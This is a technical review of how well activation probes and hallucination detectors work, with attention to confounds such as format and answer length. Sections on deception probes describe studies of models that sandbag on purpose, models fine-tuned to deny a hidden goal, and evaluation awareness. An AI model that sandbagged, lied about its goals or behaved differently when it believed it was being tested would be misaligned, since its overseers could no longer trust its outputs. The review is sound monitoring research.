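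A failed steering test also isn't strong evidence about what a probe detects. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, notes that the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for changing it. A model may not use the information that a probe can detect, and Dai, Gao and colleagues found this in early layers in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026).

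The data show that this design can't separate reasoning type from format. Telling them apart would require several benchmarks for each kind of reasoning, some for training the probe and others for testing it. A probe that had only learned to recognise its training benchmarks should do no better than chance on new ones, as long as the new ones use different formats. Sahoo and colleagues suggest writing all three kinds of problem in the same format with similar vocabulary, or probing for subtypes of reasoning within one benchmark.

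### Does the prompt look like a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) subtracted the average activation in deployment contexts from the average in testing contexts to look for a direction that represents this distinction. But test prompts often come from benchmarks with a rigid layout, while examples of ordinary use tend to be chat messages.

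*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied layout and context separately. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the chat messages 113, so Devbunova selected chat messages to match the distribution of question lengths, leaving 1,076 prompts of each kind. Devbunova trained one probe to separate the two sets using the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A second probe's training data also included chat messages that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a benchmark of dialogues. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as evaluation at layer 24.

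| Prompts | Intended label | Probe trained on two sets | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100% |

Length is unlikely to explain the 94.5%, since the texts in the probe's two training sets were similar in length and the rewritten messages were only slightly longer. Tone doesn't explain it either. When the language model made chat messages sound academic without changing their layout, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

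The 94.5% may not be errors. A chat message rewritten as a four-option quiz question looks like a test, while the opening line of a dialogue contains nothing to suggest one. A model that classified these prompts sensibly might therefore give the same answers as the first probe.

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the concept, but its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts. With thousands of coordinates, a linear boundary can usually separate any two of four clusters from the other two, so the probe could have learned to recognize each source individually. One could test this by training a probe on an arbitrary grouping, such as benchmark questions and chat messages against the other two sets. If that probe did just as well, the 7.2% would not be evidence of a general concept.

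Devbunova's test on new sources also suggests that the probes don't detect a general concept of evaluation. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as evaluation. However, these prompts are plain requests with little to mark them as tests, so the model may still recognise more obvious tests.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) matched its examples more closely, using 16 pairs of prompts for the same task. The prompts in each pair had the same style, length and topic, and differed only in wording that suggested a test or real use. This rules out length and layout as explanations, but the probe could still be detecting words such as "benchmark" rather than any recognition that a test is taking place.

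### Harmful requests with the harm removed

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained linear classifiers that distinguished harmful prompts from ordinary instructions with 98.6–100% accuracy. They then had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a request for instructions. The classifiers still flagged 63–92% of the edited prompts as harmful.

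When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to 83–100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned typical phrasings of harmful requests. But the edited prompts kept the originals' phrasing and length, and paraphrasing can change both, so length may have contributed.

There was also little need for the classifiers to learn more than surface features of the text. Their harmless training examples came from general instruction datasets, in which requests rarely resemble harmful ones. Simple classifiers based on counts of words and short phrases were usually more than 95% accurate on the same kind of data.

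Tsatsos (2026) got a different result with better training data in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. The data came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, such as questions about killing a computer process and killing a person. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of every prompt, so the number of tokens averaged didn't vary with prompt length. Tsatsos also tested the probes on types of prompt that weren't in their training data.

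| Score | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length alone | 0.508 | Not reported |
| Best classifier using only the text | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Probes in four models | 0.878–0.931 | 0.669–0.840 |

Prompt length barely separated the two classes on XSTest, so it can't account for the probes' performance there. The probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the text classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, but a stronger text classifier might have narrowed this gap.

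On OR-Bench, a set of prompts from a different source, the probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. They flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts, 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. Some of the apparent errors may come from OR-Bench's labels, which are based on its own moderation process.

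### Deception probes and the pooling rule

In *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (2025), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research trained probes to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set consisted of honest and deceptive responses in role-playing scenarios. The probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on Apollo's published tests.

*Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* ran Apollo's texts through five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and trained new probes on activations averaged over the whole response. On the dataset they had trained on, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. Across 30 tests on datasets they had not trained on, the average was 0.468. The probes trained on role-playing did worst on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers. Their AUROCs there were 0.157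 to 0.273, so they tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than sandbagging ones.

Format was one possible reason, because the role-playing responses are free dialogue, while the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions in a fixed structure. A 2026 follow-up by the same researcher replaced each of 912 sandbagging responses with a one-sentence template stating the same answer. The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained separate role-playing probes for two pooling rules.

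| Tokens averaged | Original responses | Fixed template | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The same edit to the responses can therefore raise or lower a probe's AUROC, depending on which tokens the researcher averages.

An AUROC of 0.221 is a strong ranking in the wrong direction, since reversing the probe's sign would turn it into 0.779. With the template, the AUROC rose by 0.207 to 0.428, and a reversed probe would score only 0.572. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the probe became better at detecting deception. The template removed most of the information that the whole-response probe had been ranking by, and these scores don't identify what that information was.

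The experiment can't identify the cause, because the template changes several things at once. It makes responses similar in length, puts the answer near the end, and removes the reasoning that the honest and deceptive labels were based on. A sentence that only states an answer may not express any deception. The two probes also learned different weights, so the difference could come from training as well as from scoring.

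The result may not hold for other model families. The main test used only one Llama model, and in exploratory tests on Gemma-2-9B, the template had almost no effect on whole-response pooling. Removing only the markup tags from the responses didn't meaningfully improve the whole-response scores.

The sandbagging data have a similar problem to the reasoning data. Models were told to fail questions about dangerous knowledge, so most deceptive responses came from one benchmark (WMDP) and most honest ones from another (MMLU). Predicting deception from the benchmark alone gives an AUROC of 0.946. The template leaves the question in the prompt, so the activations can still reflect the question's subject. The opposite effects of the template also appeared within each benchmark, but these estimates are imprecise because there were only 21 deceptive MMLU responses and 29 honest WMDP ones.

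Other evidence suggests that the design of the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, matters more than the pooling rule. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that system prompt design explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, much more than the training data, layer or pooling rule did. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black to White Performance Boost* (2025) found that averaging over the full response was among the best methods across several datasets, while probes on single tokens did worse.

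### Setting truth against the other cues

If researchers use system prompts to tell a model to be honest in half their examples and to lie in the other half, a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 responses from three models. The models answered factual questions either as a normal assistant or as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther.

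They then placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt, so the prompt no longer revealed the label. Many of the probes failed, especially in this version. *Position* reports a related problem with Apollo's probes, which often flagged honest texts containing sarcasm or recited falsehoods.

von Klinski and colleagues also built datasets in which truth and another cue pointed in opposite directions. In one, the model had to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets, breaking the instruction, while a wrong answer followed it. A probe that tracks compliance instead of truth will rank these answers backwards, whereas in a dataset that only balanced the two it would score around 0.5. The other datasets opposed truth to how likely an answer was and to what a character believed. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the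 three tests. A new linear probe, whose training data included answers that conflicted with instructions, passed them all, so the failures aren't inherent to linear probes.

Token count is harder to oppose to deception, because instructions to lie usually make a prompt longer. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, encountered this with a score called residual rank. It arranges the activations in a table with one row per token and calculates how much of the table lies outside its eight main directions:

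RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

The singular values σ, from largest to smallest, give the size of the table along each direction. A text with eight tokens or fewer has at most eight directions, so its score is 0. Longer texts tend to score higher.

Nyoma compared lies and honest answers about 20 facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Lies scored 1.49 times as high on average. After Nyoma padded the honest prompts with repeated filler to match the token counts, the ratio fell to 1.33, and the lie still scored higher for every fact. But an honest role-playing prompt of the same length would be a better comparison, because repeated filler adds few new directions to the table, while the role-playing instructions in the lie prompts add many. Nyoma acknowledges that a linear probe from the same study has a similar weakness, since all of its lie prompts used one role-playing template.

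### The same denial, true or false

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, balanced length in a training set of 163,016 honest and deceptive transcripts. Within each source, they removed examples until the share of deceptive responses was about the same across all ranges of response length and message count. About 39,000 responses were stock phrases that appeared under both labels, so the probe had to use the context to classify them. For example, "Yes" can be an honest or dishonest reply to "Did you answer accurately?", depending on the earlier answer.

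A later test covered cases in which even the full transcript didn't reveal the label, using eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two of these models could deny the same goal in transcripts with the same structure, but only one would be lying. A probe that combines information from several layers and tokens separated these denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

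That comparison involves two different models, so a difference unrelated to honesty could contribute to the result. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared false and true denials within each model. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 in five of the models, and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 in the other three. The questions in this second comparison named different goals, but the probes hadn't trained on questions about these goals, so they couldn't have learned which goals went with lying.

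These results are strong evidence that a probe can detect more than the format of a text. But the models' output probabilities contained similar information. The probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, while a score based on how likely each model was to admit lying had a median of 0.913.

The score of 0.63 came from a model trained to deliberately fail maths questions. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model failing on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without such an example, the model may not have believed it had that goal, in which case its denial wasn't a lie.

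## Do detectors of wrong answers beat answer length?

A model can also give a false answer without lying. Researchers call a fluent but false answer a hallucination, and many have tried to detect hallucinations from the model's activations. If wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, counting tokens also detects some of them, with almost no computation. A detector that needs access to the activations should at least outperform a token count.

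### How the spread of activations becomes a score

*INSIDE* (2024) introduced EigenScore, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ. The model answers the question K times with some randomness, and the researcher takes one vector from the activations behind each answer. The covariance matrix of these vectors describes how they vary together, and its eigenvalues λ are the variances along its main directions. EigenScore is the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues:

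log det = log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ_K

If all the answers mean the same thing, their vectors should lie close together and the score should be low. If the model is guessing, the vectors should spread out. The score also depends on norm. For example, eigenvalues of 4 and 1 give a score of log 4, or about 1.4. Halving every vector divides both eigenvalues by four and lowers the score to about −1.4 without changing any vector's direction.

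Answer length can affect the score even though each answer supplies one vector and token count doesn't change the size of the matrix. Long answers leave more room for differences in wording. Activations also encode length and position, so answers that stop at different points can have different vectors even if they agree. If each vector is an average over tokens, though, averaging should make long answers look more alike and lower the score.

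Effective rank estimates how many directions a set of activations uses. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) adapted it as a hallucination detector. The method divides each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then computes

effective rank = exp(−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …))

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. As with Nyoma's residual rank, token count limits the score. Each token adds one row of activations, so the maximum score is 5 for a five-token answer and 50 for a 50-token answer.

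The paper treats a low effective rank as a sign of hallucination, because the model may be ignoring part of its input. If wrong answers are longer, their higher token count pushes effective rank up instead.

### Answer length as a rival detector

*The Illusion of Progress* compared these and other detectors with answer length. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered about 11,600 questions from three datasets: NQ-Open (Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and SQuAD (without its usual passages). For each question, the researchers drew ten random answers for the detectors and one low-randomness answer to grade. GPT-4o-mini graded that answer against a reference answer, and the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations.

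The AUROCs below are averages over the three datasets, with five worked examples in each prompt. Semantic entropy, which doesn't use activations, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

| Score | Correlation with length (Llama) | Correlation with length (Mistral) | AUROC (Llama) | AUROC (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.747 | 0.694 |
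| Effective rank | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length of one answer | | | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of several answers | | | 0.721 | 0.713 |

Mean length beat effective rank on both models, but it beat EigenScore only on Mistral. Without the worked examples, EigenScore scored slightly higher than mean length on both models, with 0.686 against 0.680 on Llama and 0.656 against 0.645 on Mistral.

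The paper also says that length heuristics rival or exceed semantic entropy. That is too strong for the results with GPT-4o-mini's labels. Semantic entropy had the higher average on both models, and mean length beat it in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset and tied it in another.

### Labels that penalise long answers

Many earlier evaluations graded answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and its reference share in the same order. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is the same length divided by the number of words in the reference. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Researchers often treat an answer with an F1 below 0.3 as a hallucination.

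This rule marks many correct answers as wrong. In an example from *The Illusion of Progress*, a model is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replies with a twelve-word sentence ending in "1813". The reference answer is "1813", so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15. For any one-word reference, a correct answer of n words has an F1 of 2/(n + 1), which falls below 0.3 at six words.

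Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, a sample that deliberately included cases where ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini disagreed. They agreed that 40% of the answers ROUGE-L had marked wrong were wrong, compared with 74% of those GPT-4o-mini had marked wrong. This sample probably makes ROUGE-L look worse than it is on typical answers.

Replacing ROUGE-L labels with GPT-4o-mini's lowered the scores of answer length and of detectors that correlate with it. For Mistral without worked examples, the average AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.644 for answer length and from 0.817 to 0.656 for EigenScore. The largest drop that the paper highlights is 45.9%, for a detector based on perplexity whose AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is relative to the new AUROC, and the drop is 31% of the original.

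Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how labelling errors affect such comparisons. Suppose that, among right answers and among wrong ones, labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's score. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their formula then simplifies to

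measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.71. The labels shrink every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so the detectors' ranking doesn't change.

The ranking of detectors can change when the labels and the detector scores share a length bias. Suppose half of all answers are right, half are long, and length is unrelated to being right. The labelling rule marks an answer as right only if it is both right and short. A detector that flags long answers has a true AUROC of 0.5. But every answer labelled right is short, and two thirds of those labelled wrong are long, so its measured AUROC is 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 0.83. A detector that flags short answers also has a true AUROC of 0.5, but its measured AUROC on the same data would be 0.17.

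Some scores are biased by length because of how they are calculated. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 after 10 tokens and 0.015 after 40. A probe can also learn a length bias from its training data. If long answers are labelled wrong more often than short ones, the probe can fit the labels better by reading length from the activations.

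Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores on four models and four datasets, using seven ways of labelling answers. Token and character counts were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when a language model judged the answers. Four people graded each of 450 answers, and their grades agreed best with the language-model judges. However, a judge can share biases other than length with a detector, especially if the same model serves as both.

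### Are wrong answers really longer?

Biased labels can create a link between answer length and error, but *The Illusion of Progress* still found a link when GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers. Its length baselines did better than those of Santilli and colleagues, and the prompts may explain part of the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which keeps answers similar in length. *The Illusion of Progress* used a prompt requesting an answer "as briefly as possible", and some responses still exceeded 100 tokens.

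Refusals may also contribute, because a sentence declining to answer is longer than a one-word answer such as "Paris". With worked examples, Llama refused 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions. But refusals can't account for the whole pattern, because length still had an AUROC of 0.729 for Mistral on TriviaQA, where the model refused only 11 of 3,842 questions.

If a single false statement makes the entire response a hallucination, the hallucination rate should rise with length, because every extra sentence is another chance for an error. With an independent 5% risk per sentence, 23% of five-sentence responses would contain an error, as would 64% of twenty-sentence ones. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports a pattern of this kind on one dataset, where the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest.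 The uncertainty scores in that study had no consistent relation to length, though, so length didn't explain the performance of all of them.

The type of question can also produce the link between length and wrong answers. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) gave six models that process images questions about 856 chest X-rays. Across more than 15,000 responses, length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.782, and for one model the AUROC was 0.908. Adding other features raised the overall AUROC by only 0.015.

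Much of length's ability to predict hallucinations came from mixing different tasks. When Wang and Li asked for a possible diagnosis, responses averaged 1,876 characters, and the five models that generate text hallucinated in more than 96% of them. Yes-or-no questions about a specific finding produced responses of about 299 characters and hallucination rates of 21–65%. Within the yes-or-no questions, length had an AUROC of 0.449, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Question type is a confounder because it affects both length and the risk of error.

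### Benchmarks that length alone can solve

In some datasets, the link between length and correctness comes from how researchers wrote or collected the wrong answers. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes a detector that reads activations to pick the correct answer from several candidates. The researchers first checked how often the shortest candidate was correct. On two-option versions of TriviaQA and HaluEval, it was correct 88.8% and 95.9% of the time, so they excluded both datasets.

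A further problem with HaluEval is that people wrote its correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. A classifier that used only which words an answer contained separated the correct answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.966.

Choosing the shortest answer did worse than chance on all twelve datasets that the researchers kept, but those datasets may still contain length cues. On OpenBookQA, this rule found the correct option for only 3.8% of questions, where guessing would give 25%. This may be because the correct option is often the longest. Ties in length could also produce a low figure, particularly in datasets whose wrong options differ from the correct one by a single fact. Testing whether choosing the longest answer does better than chance would help to tell these explanations apart.

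Detectors can use shortcuts in the text other than length. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 detectors on six datasets, four of which put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. A baseline that compared only the wording of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. This baseline had the reference answer, so its score doesn't measure how well a text classifier without one would do.

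The other two datasets contain answers that models generated freely. On HaluBench, only probes trained on labelled examples consistently beat chance, with AUROCs up to 0.91. On RAGTruth, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The wording baseline was at chance on both datasets. However, it measures word overlap, so differences in length could still have helped the probes on HaluBench.

### What a correlation with length leaves open

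EigenScore's correlation of 0.89 with length on Mistral doesn't mean that it contains nothing else. If a score has correlation r with length, and length has correlation s with being wrong, the score's own correlation with being wrong can lie anywhere in the range

rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

With r = 0.89 and s = 0.3, this range runs from −0.17 to 0.70, so the score could be useless or much better than length. The score may correlate with length partly because it detects wrong answers, which may be both longer and more varied. To find out, researchers have to compare answers of similar length or check whether the score improves a prediction that already uses length.

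*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) compared answers of similar length from models that operate software by writing short structured commands, for example to book a flight. A command counted as hallucinated if it used the wrong tool or contained a value the user never gave, such as an invented date. The paper's detector, the Latent Critic, is a small trained add-on that modifies the activations of a copy of the model as it processes the command, then identifies any unsupported value.

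The researchers divided 303 commands into four equal groups by length and compared the Latent Critic with a separate language model trained on the same examples:

| Characters in the command | Share hallucinated | AUROC of the Latent Critic | AUROC of the separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 45% | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90–127 | 61% | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128–173 | 58% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174–853 | 70% | 0.955 | 0.903 |

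Longer commands were wrong more often, but the shares in the table imply an AUROC of only about 0.59 for a detector that uses only the length group. A score based only on length would also do little better than chance within the narrower groups. The Latent Critic had an AUROC above 0.95 in all four groups, so length can't explain most of its performance. Its AUROC was 0.865 for the longest tenth of commands, but that estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only 31 commands.

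The result is less informative about what ordinary activations contain, because the add-on changes them. A linear probe on the unmodified activations had an overall AUROC of 0.782, which fell to 0.616 on commands from another dataset. The researchers did not break those figures down by length.

*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) tested a detector that needs only the model's output probabilities for the first meaningful token of an answer. The detector scores 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if the top 100 tokens are equally likely. Its average AUROC on two sets of factual questions and three models was 0.820, compared with 0.793 for sampling ten more answers and measuring how many agreed in meaning.

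This confidence score had a correlation of −0.11 to −0.25 with answer length. Gabriel and Wang then used partial correlation to control for whether the answer was correct. The correlation shrank to between −0.02 and −0.05 in four of the six combinations of model and dataset, but stayed at about −0.18 for Llama and Mistral on TriviaQA.

They conclude that correctness mostly explains the link between confidence and length. Showing that confidence predicts correctness among answers of equal length would require removing the effect of length instead. But length accounts for at most 6.5% of the variance in confidence, so it is unlikely to be the main reason the detector works.

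### What activations add to the output

Even a detector that beats answer length may only duplicate information available in the text and its probabilities. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much activations add to a detector that already has this information, in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. Their baseline combined five kinds of evidence: the answer itself, surface features such as length, the wording, the output probabilities together with agreement between repeated answers, and the prompt. They fitted a separate classifier to each kind and a final classifier to the five resulting scores, then added a sixth score from a linear probe on activations.

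Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did two cybersecurity tasks. In one, they supplied catalogue identifiers for attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions. The last column gives the gain as a share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect AUROC of 1.

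| Model and task | Baseline | Activations alone | Both | Gain | Share of remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 17% |

Activations alone did much better on the identifier task, but they improved on the baseline far less there, largely because the baseline was already almost perfect. For Qwen, the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. Some identifiers appeared in both the training and test data, so the classifier could learn which ones were invented. Relative to the room left for improvement, the gains on the two tasks were similar.

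The gain also depends on how complete the baseline is. For Llama's multiple-choice answers, it was 0.060 when the baseline included only the text of the chosen option, and 0.039 when it also included the model's full response. A study that compares activations with answer length alone could therefore credit the activations with information already in the wording.

The result also depends on the probe. In an earlier comparison on Qwen's multiple-choice answers, a linear probe added 0.029, while a small neural network added 0.0045, with a 95% interval that included zero.

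Whether activations do better than output probabilities also depends on the kind of error. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* compared its detector with a rule that picks the candidate answer with the highest average log-probability per token. The rule uses the average because a total would favour short answers. On eight reasoning datasets, the detector chose correctly 73.1% of the time and the probability rule 55.1%. On three datasets whose wrong options change one fact in a correct text, the probability rule was better by 5 to 14 percentage points.

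## Does a different similarity measure remove the problem?

Comparing a detector with answer length can reveal a length effect but doesn't remove it. Researchers often try to remove it by changing the similarity measure. They subtract the average activation, discard the strongest directions, or replace cosine with a score such as CKA. These changes solve part of the problem, and some introduce new biases.

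### Subtracting the average activation

Averaging over more tokens raises the cosine between unrelated texts because every activation contains the same shared vector μ. An obvious remedy is to estimate μ from a large collection of texts and subtract it from every activation. Suppose two texts also have some content s in common, at right angles to μ, so that each activation is

h_i = μ + s + σε_i

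Before the subtraction, the expected cosine between two such texts of n tokens each is about

(‖μ‖² + ‖s‖²) / (‖μ‖² + ‖s‖² + σ²d/n)

Afterwards it is about

‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + σ²d/n)

The noise term σ²d/n is still there, and it still shrinks as texts get longer. These are the cosines when σ²d is 4,096, as in Mitra and Kumar's simulation, and both μ and s have norm 10:

| Tokens in each text | Unrelated texts, before | Unrelated texts, after | Same content, before | Same content, after |
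|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Unrelated texts no longer look similar at any length. But for texts with the same content, similarity now rises by 0.76 between 10 and 1,000 tokens, up from 0.65. A researcher who compared short paraphrases with long ones would still conclude that the long ones are closer in meaning.

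The collection used to estimate μ also has to resemble the texts under study, or the subtraction may remove only part of μ. Mitra and Kumar recommend reducing anisotropy to weaken the length effect, but a partial reduction can strengthen it. In the middle layers of GPT-2, where random words have an average cosine of about 0.6, the formula gives two unrelated texts a cosine of 0.94 at 10 tokens and 0.99 at 100. Subtracting only half of μ lowers these cosines to 0.79 and 0.97, which roughly triples the difference between them.

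Subtracting the mean also forces some cosines to be negative. With two groups of equal size, the overall mean lies halfway between their centroids, so the centred centroids have a cosine of −1 even if the groups are almost identical. With eleven groups whose centred centroids have equal norms, the cosines average −0.1. A negative cosine between two programming languages therefore doesn't mean the model represents them as opposites.

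### Estimating the noise from random halves

A researcher can estimate the remaining noise from the text itself. After subtracting μ, they split the tokens at random into two halves and average each half. Both averages contain s, but their noise comes from different tokens and is almost at right angles, so their dot product is about ‖s‖². The corrected cosine uses these dot products in place of the squared norms:

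corrected cosine = (x̄ · ȳ) / √((x₁ · x₂)(y₁ · y₂))

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the two whole texts, and x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂ are the averages over their halves. For the 100-token texts in the table, x̄ · ȳ is about 100 and each squared norm is about 141, so the uncorrected cosine is 0.71. The dot product between the two halves of each text is about 100, so the corrected cosine is 1, the correct value for texts with the same content.

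A caption mentions only part of a scene, so two captions of the same scene give different activations. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) compares language models with an image model using several captions per scene. It splits CKA into the agreement between the models' average representations of each scene and a reliability factor for each model. Psychologists have corrected correlations for measurement noise in a similar way for over a century, and here the noise comes from the choice of caption.

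The correction changed the ranking of models. A sentence encoder with 22 million parameters beat every 7-billion-parameter language model when Kutlu used single captions, but after the correction it fell behind the Pythia models on video clips. Among the Pythia models, uncorrected CKA decreased as model size increased, largely because the bigger models represented different captions of a scene less consistently.

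Kutlu also tested the correction by using two captions per clip to predict the CKA for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions. The predictions differed from the measured values by at most 0.004 on average. The standard Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with the number of measurements, gave values about 0.01 too low. That formula works for a cosine between two texts if the token noise is independent, but for CKA it underestimates the benefit of averaging unless the noise varies along the same directions as the content, in the same proportions.

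The correction is harder to apply to tokens than to captions because neighbouring tokens have correlated noise. A random split puts many neighbours in opposite halves, so the correction treats some of their shared noise as content and is too small. Splitting the text into its first and second halves avoids most of this, but the correction then treats any change of topic or position as noise and is too large. For very short texts, the dot product between the halves can be negative, which leaves the corrected cosine undefined.

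The correction also can't remove anything that stays constant throughout a text. Kutlu points out that habits shared by all caption writers count as part of the scene. Similarly, the language or layout of a text would count as part of its content.

### Removing components and whitening

Subtracting the mean leaves the directions along which activations vary most, and these can still dominate a cosine. One remedy is to remove the first few principal components. Whitening goes further by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction.

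Both remedies assume that the strong directions carry little of interest. This was true of PC1 in the text classification tasks that Delisle and Tan tried, where removing it barely changed probe accuracy. But Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, found the opposite in image classifiers. They trained networks with the same architecture from different random starts on pictures in ten classes. The similarities between two networks lay mainly in their strongest directions, and near the output there were about ten of these, matching the number of classes. Removing the top ten components there would discard most of what the networks share.

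Whitening has a further problem when there are fewer texts than dimensions. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score unaffected by whitening then gives the same result for all activations whose rows are linearly independent. If a researcher centres and fully whitens the activations for 100 texts in 4,096 dimensions, every pair of texts has a cosine of −1/99, or about −0.01, whether the two are paraphrases or unrelated. Even with enough texts, whitening enlarges weak directions that may contain only noise.

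A researcher can limit the damage by fitting the whitening on a much larger collection of texts, or by shrinking the strong directions without making all directions equal. They then have to check whether this keeps the signal, using a property the model is known to represent.

### How CKA works

CKA compares two tables of activations, usually from two models or two layers, whose rows correspond to the same inputs. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for neural networks because, unlike scores unaffected by whitening, it can still tell activations apart when there are more dimensions than inputs. The linear version has four steps:

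1. Subtract the mean of every column, giving the tables X and Y.
2. Within each table, take the dot product of every pair of rows. With n inputs, this gives two n × n tables of similarities, XXᵀ and YYᵀ.
3. Multiply the two similarity tables entry by entry and add up the results.
4. Divide by the norms of the two similarity tables, treating each as one long vector.

The result is a cosine between two patterns of similarity. It runs from 0 to 1, and an equivalent formula is

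CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the norm of a table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If each model has only one coordinate, CKA is simply the squared correlation. For three inputs with the values −1, 0 and 1 in one model and −2, 1 and 1 in the other, it is 3²/(2 × 6) = 0.75.

CKA stays the same if a researcher rotates either table's coordinates, multiplies a whole table by one number, or adds the same vector to every row, but it changes if they stretch some directions more than others. Mitra and Kumar are therefore wrong to say that no invertible linear map affects it, since those maps include uneven stretching. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that duplicating some of a network's features can also change the score.

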